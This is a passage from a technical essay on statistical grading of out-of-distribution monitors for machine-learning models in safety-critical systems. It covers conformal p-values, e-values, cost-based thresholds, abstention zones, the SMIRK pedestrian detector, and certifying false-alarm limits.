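| False alarms | 999 | 950 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 8% | 83% |

Both columns use the same monitor and threshold. An input with a p-value of 0.01 could be almost certainly fine or probably unfit, depending on how often unfit inputs arrive.

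For inputs that arrive in batches, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure partly solves the problem. It can control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false, without anyone knowing π. The procedure sorts the p-values of a batch of m inputs from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the first k inputs. In a demonstration of nonconform on space shuttle data, with 1,000 reference inputs and a target rate of 20%, 18% of the alarms were false and the detector caught 99% of the anomalies.

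The p-values in a batch are dependent because they share a reference set. If the reference scores happen to be low, all the new p-values tend to come out low together, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates. Bates, Candès and colleagues proved in *Testing for outliers with conformal p-values* (2023) that this dependence is positive, which is enough for the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee to hold.

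The procedure needs a large reference set. If a batch of 100 inputs contains a single anomaly and the target is that at most 10% of alarms are false on average, the anomaly needs a p-value of 0.001, which requires at least 999 reference inputs. With ten equally clear anomalies, each would need a p-value of only 0.01. A braking system also cannot wait for the rest of the batch. Versions of the procedure exist for inputs that arrive one at a time, but Hennhöfer and colleagues note that they are more conservative because they must decide without the later p-values. The guarantee covers only the average share of false alarms, so it does not give the probability that a particular alarm is false.

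### Likelihood ratios and calibrated probabilities

A likelihood ratio adds the missing comparison with unfit inputs by dividing the score's density among unfit inputs by its density among normal ones. The same ratio for whole inputs would fix a density model, but an engineer with verified examples of unfit and normal inputs can compute it for the score instead. Suppose that 18% of unfit inputs and 1% of normal inputs score between 7 and 8. The ratio for a score of 7.3 is then about 18. Multiplying the odds that an input is unfit by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the score. If 5% of inputs are unfit, the odds rise from 1:19 to 18:19, a probability of 49%. If 0.1% are unfit, the same score gives a probability of 1.8%.

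Verified unfit inputs can also show that a detector ranks inputs in the wrong order. An image from a covered lens may have a very low Mahalanobis score, as Müller and Hein's analysis of short feature vectors implies. Its p-value would then be close to 1, but a likelihood ratio estimated from examples that included covered lenses would be high at both ends of the scale.

Engineers who have only a few labelled outliers can use them to re-weight conformal p-values, as Liang, Sesia and Sun (2022) do in *Integrative conformal p-values for powerful out-of-distribution testing with labeled outliers*. This can make the test better at detecting outliers, but the result is still a p-value, not a probability that the input is unfit.

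A grade can be read as the probability that an input is unfit if three conditions hold. First, someone must have checked, for a sample of inputs, whether the model could be relied on, not merely whether the inputs looked odd. Second, the unfit inputs in that sample must resemble those the system will meet. Third, the engineer must know roughly what share of inputs will be unfit in use, so that they can correct the odds if the sample had a different share. Without these conditions, a grade only ranks inputs by how unusual they are, although a conformal p-value also limits the false-alarm rate.

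These conditions are hard to meet in a mature system because unfit inputs are rare. If one input in a thousand is unfit, engineers would have to check about 300,000 randomly sampled inputs to calibrate ten bands of scores with 30 unfit inputs in each. They can instead create unfit inputs, as Dario and colleagues did with fog and blur, but then the probability applies to those kinds of damage and not to the debris on the landing pad.

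### E-values and the logic of a bet

Some statisticians doubt that p-values measure evidence at all. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, cite the American Statistical Association, which holds that a p-value alone is not a good measure of evidence about a hypothesis. They propose the e-value as another candidate. An e-value E is never negative, and its average over normal inputs is at most 1:

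$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{normal}}[E]\le 1$$

An e-value E can be read as the payout, in dollars, of a one-dollar bet that the input is not normal, settled once the score is known. If the input is normal, the bet makes no profit on average, so a large payout is evidence that the input is not normal. Markov's inequality limits false alarms. A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 has probability at most α of reaching 1/α, so a normal input gets an e-value of 100 or more at most 1% of the time.

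The likelihood ratio of two fixed densities is an e-value, since its average over the normal density is

$$\int \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,p(x)\,dx=\int q(x)\,dx=1$$

The algebra works for any density q, so an engineer can guess what anomalies look like. A bad guess will mean more missed anomalies but will not break the false-alarm limit, as long as the normal density p is correct. A calibrated probability, however, will be wrong if the guess is bad.

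Chugg and colleagues give an example in which nobody describes the alternative. If a file of supposedly random bits shrinks under ordinary zip compression, the number of bits saved is the base-2 logarithm of an e-value. Saving ten bits gives an e-value of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which is strong evidence against randomness, although nobody believes that the zip program describes how the bits arose. An engineer who has no labelled faults is in a similar position.

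Conformal p-values can also be converted. One formula, which nonconform uses when it accumulates evidence over a stream, gives

$$E=\frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}$$

A p-value of 0.02 becomes an e-value of 3.5, and 0.01 becomes 5. An e-value of 100 requires a p-value of 0.000025, which takes at least 39,999 reference inputs. *Improved thresholds for e-values* (2024) describes a more lenient rule of thumb from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, which equates a p-value of 0.05 with an e-value of about 3.2, and 0.01 with 10. The paper adds that this correspondence can be arbitrary, because it depends on how the e-value is distributed.

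The two scales can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose normal readings have mean 0, a known fault produces readings with mean 5, and both have variance 1. For a reading of 2, *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives a p-value of about 0.023 and an e-value of about 0.08. The reading is unusual for a normal input but far more unusual for the fault. The e-value should reassure an engineer watching for that one fault, but not one concerned about faults in general, because it accounts for only one alternative.

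A low e-value is not always evidence that an input is normal. A bet that pays one dollar whatever happens meets the definition of an e-value, but its payout is not evidence of anything. Chugg and colleagues count a low e-value as support for normality only when it compares normality with a real alternative and would still be a fair bet if the two were swapped.

E-values have an advantage for repeated observations, since their running product stays valid if each one is valid given everything seen before. This condition is hard to meet with camera frames. Multiplying the e-values of three nearly identical frames, each with a value of 5, would give 125, although the second and third frames add almost no new evidence.

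### An error estimate in degrees

An operator may care more about how wrong the output might be than about how strange the input is. Kühne, März and Gühmann (2021), in *Securing Deep Learning Models with Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection*, estimate the output error by running the guarded model on both the original input and the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. If the model is a classifier, the monitor rejects the input when the two answers differ, so it needs no threshold.

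If the model predicts a quantity, the monitor compares its predictions from the input and from the reconstruction. It multiplies the difference by a constant to estimate the error. Kühne and colleagues tested this on a simulated catalyst in a car's exhaust system, where the model predicted a temperature. They chose 1.16, the constant that made the estimated errors match the real ones most closely. If the model predicted 400 °C from the input and 395 °C from the reconstruction, the estimated error would be 5.8 °C. Fitting the constant requires normal inputs with known correct outputs, but no examples of faults.

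On clean data, the estimate differed from the true error by 0.63 °C on average. This barely changed when noise of 5 °C or 10 °C was added to the input temperature, at 0.60 °C and 0.67 °C respectively. When the researchers delayed the input temperature by two seconds, the discrepancy doubled to 1.26 °C and they judged the estimate unreliable. A delayed signal still looks normal, so the autoencoder can probably reproduce it, and the model then makes much the same error on the original and reconstructed inputs. The grade is in degrees Celsius, the most useful unit, but it measures the difference between two predictions, which can be small even when both are wrong.

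### SafeML and grades for whole batches

If every score rises slightly, each p-value may look ordinary even though the group as a whole does not. *SafeML* (Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, 2020) therefore compares the distribution of a batch of recent inputs with that of the training data. One of its measures is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the two cumulative distribution curves. If 50% of training readings but 80% of recent ones fall below 20 °C, the distance is at least 0.3.

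The system keeps running while the distance is small. If it needs more inputs for a reliable estimate, it continues to collect them, and if the distance implies low accuracy, a human or an automatic controller takes over. But the distance is only a rough guide to accuracy. In a test on artificial data with two features, a simple linear classifier's accuracy fell as low as 51%, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance implied 77% and another distance implied 99%. For four more capable classifiers, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov estimate was within seven percentage points of the lowest accuracy.

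SafeML originally gave a yes-or-no answer. Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues replaced it with the expected share of wrong outputs in the batch in *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (2023). A pedestrian detector could then apply a stricter limit near a school, for instance. To learn how distance relates to error, they assembled labelled batches of traffic-sign photographs with artificial fog and frost, varying the share of errors between batches. They then fitted a curve and applied it to new batches of 50 images.

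With a cut-off of 50% expected errors, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov version rejected 11 batches with fog and frost, all correctly, and missed one. When snow replaced the fog, it rejected 14 batches, seven wrongly, and missed three. With two kinds of blur and no fog or frost, it rejected 13, five wrongly, and missed none. So the grade still detected unfamiliar damage, but its percentage was no longer accurate.

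A batch grade is also weak evidence about any one image. Replacing a single image in a batch of 50 can move the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of any feature by at most 0.02, however unusual the new image is. Collecting the batch also takes five seconds at ten images a second, and SMIRK acts on collisions less than four seconds away. SafeML is better suited to deciding whether a model should be running in present conditions than to checking its next input.

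### When two detectors disagree

Kühne and colleagues also tested their classifier monitor on 300 sensor recordings of spoken words with heavy noise added. They compared two monitors built on the same autoencoder. The first rejected any recording whose reconstruction error was above a threshold set to accept 90% of the training recordings, and it rejected all 300. The second compared the classifier's answers on the recording and on its reconstruction, as described above. It accepted 269, and the classifier got only three of those wrong.

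The noisy recordings were unfamiliar, but most were also fit for use, so each monitor was right about what it measured. Kriegel and colleagues similarly argued that opposite verdicts on whether an object is an outlier can be equally meaningful, because nobody has a generally valid definition of an outlier. When a guarded model has a stated task, though, we can check which verdict better predicts errors. Here, the comparison of answers predicted them better.

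The comparison monitor was not always a better guide than the reconstruction threshold. In a test on pen strokes that form digits, Kühne and colleagues reversed the time order of one of the two coordinates. The comparison monitor accepted 60% of these inputs, and the classifier got 73% of the accepted ones wrong. The reconstruction threshold rejected 85% of the inputs. Trust in an input therefore involves two separate grades, familiarity and expected error. Averaging them would hide the disagreement between them, which is what an engineer most needs to see.

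Combining grades makes more sense when several detectors test the same hypothesis, such as "this input is normal". In the earlier example of two correlated features, only 0.7% of normal inputs had a higher Mahalanobis score than the point (1, −1), so its p-value is 0.007. A detector that used only one of the features would give the point a p-value of about 0.32, because each of its values is one standard deviation from the mean.

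The plain average of two p-values is not a valid p-value. Suppose the first is uniform between 0 and 1, and the second equals 0.1 minus the first when the first is below 0.1 and equals the first otherwise. Each is valid alone. But their average is 0.05 whenever the first is below 0.1, which happens 10% of the time. An alarm at 0.05 would therefore have twice the intended false-alarm rate.

Doubling the average repairs this, whatever the dependence. Vovk and Wang (2012), in *Combining p-values via averaging*, derive several such corrections, which give very different answers for the point (1, −1):

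| Valid rule for two p-values | Combined p-value |
|---|---|
| Twice the smaller one (the Bonferroni method) | 0.014 |
| 2.718 times the geometric mean | 0.13 |
| Twice the arithmetic mean | 0.33 |

For K detectors, the Bonferroni method multiplies the smallest p-value by K. It suits cases where one specialised detector may be the only one to detect an anomaly, as here. Averaging the p-values suits anomalies that raise every score somewhat. With three or more detectors, the harmonic mean of the p-values multiplied by 2.718 × ln K is also a valid combined p-value.

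Fisher's method, which multiplies the p-values together, is older and often more sensitive, but it assumes that they are independent. P-values are rarely independent when two detectors score the same image or when different images share a reference set. Bates and colleagues show that with a shared reference set, a test meant to have a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of about 20.5% when the batch is large and contains three times as many inputs as the reference set.

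E-values are simpler to merge because their average is a valid e-value however the e-values depend on each other, as *Testing with p\*-values* (2020) notes. Converting 0.007 and 0.32 with the square-root formula gives e-values of about 6.0 and 0.9, which average 3.4. The resulting guarantee is weak, because normal inputs could reach 3.4 up to 29% of the time. The Bonferroni method gave 0.014 for the same input, but an engineer may use that figure only if they chose the method in advance, because trying every rule and keeping the smallest result would bring back the excess false alarms that the corrections remove.

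## Acting on a grade by lowering confidence, abstaining or handing over

With a single alarm, a system can only use the guarded model's output or switch to the fallback. A grade allows responses in between, such as slowing down, asking a person or running another check. It also lets engineers change the response when conditions or the consequences of mistakes change, without rebuilding the detector. To choose between responses, they need to know roughly how serious each mistake would be.

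### The cost of trusting and the cost of stopping

Let q be the probability that an input is unfit, given its grade. Let H be the average harm from trusting an unfit input and C the average cost of falling back on a fit one. Trusting the input then has an expected cost of qH, and falling back has an expected cost of (1 − q)C. Falling back is cheaper when

$$qH>(1-q)C,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q>\frac{C}{C+H}$$

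If a delivery drone causes $1,000 of harm on average when it trusts an unfit image, and a needless landing costs $100, it should land when q, the probability that the image is unfit, exceeds 100/1,100, or 9.1%. At that threshold, the image is still ten times as likely to be fit as unfit.

Now give the drone a third option. Slowing down costs $5 on a fit image and cuts the average harm from an unfit one to $400. The expected costs are:

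| Probability that the image is unfit | Continue | Slow down | Land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1 | $5 | $100 |
| 5% | $50 | $25 | $95 |
| 40% | $400 | $163 | $60 |

Slowing down is better than continuing when 600q > 5(1 − q), which means q is above 0.83%. Landing is better than slowing down when 400q > 95(1 − q), which means q is above 19%. Adding the option to slow down raised the landing threshold from 9.1% to 19%. Because each action has its own threshold, a monitor with only one alarm would trigger landing too often or slowing down too late.

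The thresholds apply to q, not to the raw score, so the right response to a score also depends on how common unfit inputs are. In the earlier example, a score of 7.3 meant a 49% chance that the input was unfit when 5% of inputs were unfit, and a 1.8% chance when 0.1% were. The drone should land in the first case and slow down in the second.

Stopping can be dangerous. A car that halts in a motorway lane may cause a crash, and a drone that ends its flight early may have to land somewhere unsafe. The fallback may also do harm when the input is unfit. If that harm averages F, falling back avoids only H − F, so the rule becomes q(H − F) > (1 − q)C. When F is larger than H, the system should keep using the guarded model even on certainly unfit inputs.

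### Lowering the model's stated confidence

Many guarded models already attach a probability to their output, which would give q directly if it were accurate. Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used anomaly scores to correct such a probability in *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*. They tested a DonkeyCar, a small self-driving race car, on an indoor track. Their guarded model uses one camera image to estimate the probability that the car will be safe, meaning close enough to the centre line, up to 50 steps later.

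The researchers trained the model on normal laps and tested it in darkness, with blurred images, with noise added to the steering and throttle commands, and with processing delays. The model's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks safe moments above unsafe ones, fell from 0.944 on normal laps to 0.676 in darkness, 0.774 with blur, 0.763 with noisy commands and 0.756 with delays. The model's own confidence was a poor anomaly score, with an average AUROC of 0.542, barely above chance, compared with 0.830 for an autoencoder's reconstruction error.

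The correction has four steps:

1. An autoencoder reconstructs the last 100 frames, and the monitor averages the errors. It rescales the average to a score ρ, which is 0 at or below the normal mean and reaches 1 at two standard deviations above it.
2. A second score, δ, is a Mahalanobis distance rescaled in the same way. It covers 12 measurements, such as how jerky the steering is and how uncertain a learned model of the car's motion is.
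3. The guarded model judges the current image and eight slightly altered copies, and the monitor averages the nine probabilities to get p.
4. The calibrator converts p to log-odds, divides by a "temperature" T, and converts the result back to a probability p′.

With σ for the function that turns log-odds into a probability, the last step is

$$T=T_0\,e^{\,w_\rho\rho+w_\delta\delta},\qquad p'=\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

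Mao and colleagues fitted the base temperature T₀ to normal laps and the weights w_ρ and w_δ to a mixture of normal and deliberately corrupted data. The mixture excluded the kinds of corruption used in the tests. The autoencoder needed no labelled faults, but the calibrator needed corrupted examples with known outcomes.

A higher temperature moves the probability towards 50%. If the model gives a 95% chance of safety and the anomaly scores raise T from 1 to 3, that chance falls to 73%. The chance of trouble rises from 5% to 27%, which is enough to change the drone's response in the earlier example from slowing down to landing. But a higher temperature also raises probabilities below 50%. With the same change in T, a 2% chance of safety becomes 21%, so an unfamiliar image makes a predicted accident look less likely. An engineer could prevent this by raising the temperature only when the predicted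 chance of safety is above 50%.

The researchers compared methods by expected calibration error, which groups predictions by stated confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. An error of 0.1 means an average gap of ten percentage points.

| Method | Darkness | Blur | Noisy commands | Delays | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 0.365 | 0.221 | 0.251 | 0.259 | 0.274 |
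| Temperature scaling (fixed T) | 0.305 | 0.166 | 0.194 | 0.206 | 0.218 |
| Platt scaling | 0.311 | 0.172 | 0.192 | 0.205 | 0.220 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.332 | 0.189 | 0.202 | 0.208 | 0.233 |
| Histogram binning | 0.345 | 0.207 | 0.225 | 0.238 | 0.254 |
| Density-aware calibration | 0.266 | 0.136 | 0.152 | 0.181 | 0.184 |
| Anomaly-informed calibration | 0.165 | 0.098 | 0.076 | 0.127 | 0.116 |

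The closest competitor, density-aware calibration, also adjusts the temperature, using the distance to the nearest stored examples in the model's feature space. The new method's average error was 37% lower. Part of the gain came from averaging over altered images, but without that step the anomaly scores still reduced the error to 0.142, compared with 0.218 for a fixed temperature.

Nearly all the benefit of the scores came from reconstruction error. The average was 0.116 with or without δ, even though δ was meant to catch faults in the car's motion that a camera might miss. Mao and colleagues explain that a steering fault soon takes the car somewhere unfamiliar, and the difference shows in the camera's images. Detecting a fault that never affects the view would still require a score like δ.

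An average gap of 12 percentage points is a large improvement, but it is too coarse for a threshold like the drone's 0.83%. The gap was no smaller on normal laps, at 12.1 points. Calibration also cannot restore information that the model has lost. In darkness, at the longest horizon, the model's AUROC was 0.547, so it could barely separate safe moments from unsafe ones, however well its confidence was calibrated. Because ρ averages 100 frames, an object that has just appeared hardly changes it, so the method suits lasting conditions such as darkness better than sudden obstacles.

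Uncertainty wrappers, which Michael Kläs and colleagues introduced in 2019, obtain q differently. A wrapper leaves the guarded model unchanged and sorts its inputs into groups by measurable conditions, such as rain or darkness. Labelled tests give a cautious upper estimate of the model's error rate in each group, and the wrapper assigns that estimate to every input in the group. A separate part of the wrapper estimates whether the input lies outside the model's intended scope, and an anomaly score can contribute to this second estimate. The method needs a labelled test set large enough to cover every group.

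### Leaving a middle zone to experts

When neither trusting nor stopping is clearly right, a system can abstain and ask a person. If a review costs D and always gives the right answer, it is the cheapest option when D is below both qH and (1 − q)C. The zone for abstaining is therefore

$$\frac{D}{H}<q<1-\frac{D}{C}$$

With H = $1,000 and C = $100 as before, a $10 review pays off for any q between 1% and 90%. A $60 review pays off only between 6% and 40%, and one that costs more than $91 never does.

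Solar power plants allow time for such reviews. *Risk-Based Thresholding for Reliable Anomaly Detection in Concentrated Solar Power Plants* (Estievenart, Patra and Ben Taieb, 2025) studies plants where mirrors focus sunlight on a tower's receiver, and molten salt carries the heat away through tubes. Blocked or deformed tubes can shut a plant down, so infrared cameras photograph the receiver every one to five minutes. The detector estimates how probable each image is, given the previous 30, and gives improbable images high scores.

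The system accepts an image as normal if its score is at or below a lower threshold and flags it as anomalous if the score is at or above an upper one. Images in between go to an expert. The researchers chose the two thresholds together:

1. They listed many possible pairs.
2. They used labelled images to discard every pair that failed a statistical test of the chosen limit, for example a false-alarm rate of at most 10%. If no pair passes, the system sends every image to an expert.
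3. Among the pairs left, they chose the one with the smallest sum of miss rate, false-alarm rate and abstention rate.

The last step gives the three rates equal weight, which determines how much a missed anomaly counts relative to a false alarm or an expert review. Suppose one pair of thresholds misses 2% of anomalies, raises false alarms on 5% of normal images and sends 20% of images to experts, for a sum of 27. A pair with rates of 12%, 8% and 3% has a sum of 23 and is chosen instead, although it misses six times as many anomalies. If half of 1,000 labelled images are anomalous, missing five anomalies adds as much to the sum as sending ten images to experts. One missed anomaly then counts the same as two expert reviews, which is probably far too little if the anomaly is a blocked tube. A plant could correct this by weighting the rates by its own costs.

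Estievenart and colleagues ran the system on five months of data from one plant and six from another. The false-alarm rate stayed under control and few images needed review. This is good evidence that the abstention zone is workable, though the limit in this deployment applied to false alarms, not missed faults. A detector trained at the first plant performed worse at the second, and training on both brought no improvement.

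### What abstaining costs in coverage

An abstaining monitor can always look safer by accepting fewer inputs. In *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019) therefore plot risk against coverage as the threshold changes. Coverage is the share of inputs the monitor accepts, and risk is the share of accepted inputs that the guarded model gets wrong.

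One test used a classifier with 91.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs as the guarded model. The test set combined those photographs with an equal number from another collection, and every answer on the second group counted as wrong. The anomaly score was one minus the classifier's highest class probability. Its AUROC was a respectable 0.857, but to get back to 91.9% accuracy the monitor could accept only 23% of the mixture. A perfect detector would have accepted 50%. The classifier made some errors even on the images with the lowest anomaly scores, so no threshold could remove them all.

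An autoencoder did much better on simulated driving. The researchers trained it on images of a sunny motorway, and it perfectly separated these from images of fog and city streets. The experiment did not include a model for the autoencoder to guard, so it could not show how many driving errors the monitor would have prevented.

After a rejection, Henriksson and colleagues would hand control to a "safe track" of conventional software without machine learning, which engineers can certify by established methods. They mention a precedent in newspaper printing, where a conventional controller took over the ink feed when a neural network had trouble predicting the process. They also ask whether it helps to have one neural network supervise another. Safety engineers often use two independent components for the same job, but a monitor that reads the guarded model's own confidence is hardly independent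 of it.

That dependence shows in a later comparison by the same group. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, tested three monitors on four classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. One monitor, ODIN, makes a small change to each image and softens the classifier's probabilities, which tends to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar images, ODIN had these false-alarm rates:

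| Guarded model | Other photographs | House numbers | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 56% | 10% | 8% |
| VGG16 | 61% | 45% | 99.8% |
| Wide ResNet-28 | 48% | 42% | 0.5% |
| Wide ResNet-40 | 63% | 34% | 27% |

Random noise was very easy to detect with one classifier but nearly impossible to detect with VGG16, because it activated VGG16 more strongly than real photographs did. The other two monitors also failed on VGG16, so the classifier was the cause. Some overlap with other photographs was unavoidable because the two collections share several kinds of object.

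The researchers also saved each classifier every ten passes through the training data and tested the monitors on every saved version. A monitor's AUROC differed by up to 10 points on other photographs, and up to 20 on house numbers, between versions whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A manufacturer that retrains a monitored model should therefore retest the monitor, even if the model's accuracy has not changed.

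### Calling a slower check

A drone in flight cannot wait minutes for an expert, so the drone monitor that Sinha and colleagues built in 2024 uses language models instead. A small model first compares the current flight with past flights, which takes about 0.03 seconds on a computer suitable for a drone. If this check raises an alarm, a larger model decides whether the drone should continue or divert to a recovery area, and which area to use.

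The language model takes time to answer, and a drone that keeps flying normally in the meantime may no longer be able to reach the area the model chooses. The planner therefore computes a route to every recovery area and makes all the routes identical for as long as the slowest expected answer takes. In practice, the drone slows down while it waits. In 500 simulated scenarios with 1.5 seconds allowed for the answer, the drone always reached the chosen area. A planner that kept recovery routes but ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of cases, and one that planned a route only after detecting the danger succeeded in 15%.

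These success rates measure whether the drone could carry out the decision, not whether the decision was right. In a separate test on written scenarios for an air taxi, GPT-4 called for a fallback on 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones when it reasoned step by step. Without that reasoning, the figures were 65% and 6%. But step-by-step answers took 18.9 seconds on average. The simulated drone, at its average speed of 2.5 metres per second, would fly 47 metres in that time, compared with less than 4 metres during a delay of 1.5 seconds.

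The second check allows the first threshold to be set low, because a false alarm then causes a brief slowdown instead of a landing. If 5% of normal inputs raise an alarm and the slower check wrongly confirms one in ten of those alarms, only 0.5% of normal inputs lead to a needless fallback. However, the slower check can't catch dangerous inputs that the fast detector accepts, because it runs only on flagged inputs. If each stage catches about 90% of the dangerous inputs it receives, the two together catch about 80%.

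Newer language models have replaced the ones in these tests, so the accuracy and delays are out of date, but the idea of combining a low-compute score with a model that interprets the scene has lasted. Mao and colleagues propose adding such a model's output to their calibrator as a third score, to detect out-of-place objects that reconstruction error misses, but leave this to future work.

### SMIRK's single threshold

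SMIRK has no abstention zone. Its developers set the threshold so that the number of validation images rejected was about equal to the number of outliers in the validation set. Both totals include the outliers caught, so the number of normal images wrongly rejected was also about equal to the number of outliers missed. This method of setting the threshold does not account for how much harm each type of error does. The only outliers in the development data were cylinders, which appeared in 0.23% of the images.

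Borg and colleagues tested the threshold on two further sets of images, with very different results:

| Effect of the monitor within 80 metres | Internal test | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|
| False detections removed | 431 | 307 |
| Correct detections lost | 20 | 2,762 |

In the internal test, the monitor removed about 22 false detections for every correct one it lost. In the verification, where the construction worker appeared, it lost nine correct detections for every false one it removed. At that ratio, the monitor is worthwhile only if acting on a false detection is more than nine times as harmful as losing a correct one. The ratio would be different on a real road, since 97% of the verification images showed a pedestrian.

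The balance also depends on the driver, because SMIRK does not brake when it rejects a detection. If ghost braking has a harm of 10, hitting a pedestrian has a harm of 100, and an attentive driver brakes in time in 95% of cases, then rejecting a real pedestrian causes an average harm of 5. SMIRK should then reject a detection when the chance that it is false exceeds 5/15, or 33%. If a distracted driver brakes in time in only half the cases, the average harm is 50 and the threshold rises to 83%, so a fixed threshold cannot suit both drivers.

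The team then ran the whole system in the simulator. In all 25 pedestrian scenarios the car braked as soon as it could, and it avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres away. The car never braked for the geometric shapes, and repeating the scenarios with small random changes gave no failures. Only four of the 25 scenarios featured the construction worker, so the car's success in them is weak reassurance. The monitor had rejected 3.8% of the correct detections of the worker in the verification images, and at that rate the car would still brake in all four scenarios 86% of the time.

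Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements, but one of those results is doubtful. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-frame sequences. The monitor raised that share from 0.13% to 2.3%, which is within the 3% limit used in the published test results but above the required 1%.

The safety case leaves several problems open. The simulated road contains only what the developers put there, and they could not say how to specify which other objects the training data should include. They also had to choose between detecting changes across the whole scene and detecting unfamiliar objects. An early version of the detector scored the whole image and showed promise at detecting nightfall and heavy fog, but the geometric shapes barely changed its score. Scoring only the area around the detected object solved that problem. Borg and colleagues expect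 future monitors to combine several views of the image, which would give them more than one grade to act on.

### Whether grades encourage people to accept bad inputs

A grade can make a bad input look acceptable. An operator has to respond to an alarm, but one who sees "10% unfit" may accept 10% today and 20% next week, especially if every stop costs money. If the drone could only continue or land, continuing on an image with a 20% chance of being unfit would cost $200 on average, while landing would cost $80.

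Defenders of grades can reply that a yes-or-no alarm involves the same choice, made earlier and hidden from the operator. SMIRK's threshold produced equal numbers of two very different errors, and the solar plants' formula could count a missed anomaly as equal to two expert reviews. Both settings are judgements about acceptable harm, although they look technical. Alarms can also lead people to tolerate bad inputs, because when unfit inputs are rare, most alarms can be false, and operators will learn to ignore them.

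Even if the grade is hidden, someone still has to choose how to act on it, and may choose badly under pressure. This is a reason to settle the thresholds and the trade-offs they involve before the system goes into service, and to show the operator an instruction such as "land" while the system records the grade. Raising a limit then takes a deliberate decision by someone who has to justify it, and an operator in a hurry cannot raise it for an individual flight.

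## What a certified threshold guarantees, and how much data it takes

A certificate for a threshold is a mathematical bound on how often the monitor makes a given error. It has to specify the error, the inputs covered, the confidence level and the assumptions. For SMIRK, engineers might certify with 95% confidence that the monitor rejects at most 1% of pedestrian crops from rural roads in daylight, assuming that their test crops are independent samples from such roads. This certificate would not cover night driving or limit how often the monitor accepts traffic cones.

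Write FAR(τ) for the true false-alarm rate at threshold τ, and D for the data that the engineers collected. A certificate with limit α and confidence 1 − δ means

$$P_{D}\big(\mathrm{FAR}(\tau)\le\alpha\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

This guarantee involves two probabilities. The false-alarm rate is a probability over future normal inputs, and the outer probability is over the data sets that the engineers might have drawn. If many teams each collected their own data and used δ = 5%, at most about one team in twenty would certify a threshold whose false-alarm rate exceeds the limit, and those teams could not tell this from their data.

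### The average reference set and the one actually drawn

The conformal p-value has a weaker guarantee, which averages the false-alarm rate over all possible reference sets. An operator has only one reference set and may use it for years. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* describes how far the true rate can stray. Suppose there are 999 reference scores, none of them tied, and the monitor raises an alarm when p is at most 0.01:

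1. An alarm means that the new score is above the tenth-highest reference score.
2. For each reference score, consider the share of all normal inputs that score higher. These shares behave like 999 independent random numbers, spread evenly between 0 and 1.
3. The monitor's false-alarm rate is the share for the tenth-highest score, so it is the tenth-smallest of these numbers.
4. The tenth-smallest number exceeds x exactly when at most nine of the 999 fall at or below x.

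The last step gives a binomial sum:

$$P(\mathrm{FAR}>x)=\sum_{j=0}^{9}\binom{999}{j}x^{j}(1-x)^{999-j}$$

This is the upper tail of a Beta(10, 990) distribution. Its mean is the intended 1%, but the true false-alarm rate lies between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of reference sets. Setting x to 0.01 gives 46%, so nearly half of the teams that aim for 1% this way exceed it.

A team can use a higher threshold to get a guarantee for the set actually drawn. At the fifth-highest reference score, the sum runs only from 0 to 4, and the chance that the false-alarm rate exceeds 1% falls to 2.9%. At the sixth-highest, that chance is nearly 7%, so the fifth-highest is the lowest threshold that gives 95% confidence. The average false-alarm rate at that threshold is 0.5%, half of what the team was willing to accept, but the monitor lets more unfit inputs through.

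The spread of the true rate relative to its target shrinks roughly as 1/√(nα), where n is the number of reference inputs and α is the target rate, so halving the spread takes four times as many inputs. With 1,600 reference inputs and a 1% target, there is still about a 3% chance that the true rate exceeds 1.5%.

A monitor that slows an aircraft at one grade and lands it at another needs the limits at both thresholds to hold at once. Bates and colleagues adjust the p-values so that, with a chosen confidence, the limits hold at every threshold simultaneously. With 1,000 reference inputs and 90% confidence, one version of the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to about 0.0046.

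### Testing a fixed threshold on fresh inputs

To certify an existing threshold, such as SMIRK's 0.004, a team can run the monitor on n fresh, independent normal inputs and count the alarms.

Suppose there are none. If the true false-alarm rate is q, the chance of no alarms in n inputs is (1 − q)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when

$$(1-q)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

A higher rate would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time, so this value of q, which is close to 3/n, is an upper bound with 95% confidence. Certifying a limit of 5% takes 59 inputs without an alarm, a limit of 1% takes 299, and a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995.

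The Clopper–Pearson bound extends the argument to tests with some alarms. After k alarms in n inputs, the bound is the rate q at which k or fewer alarms would occur only 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}q^{j}(1-q)^{n-j}=0.05$$

For 1,000 normal inputs, it gives:

| Alarms | Observed rate | Upper bound with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.91% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 1.05% |
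| 10 | 1.0% | 1.69% |

A monitor that raises alarms on exactly 1% of test inputs does not qualify for a 1% certificate. To qualify with 1,000 test inputs, it can raise at most four alarms.

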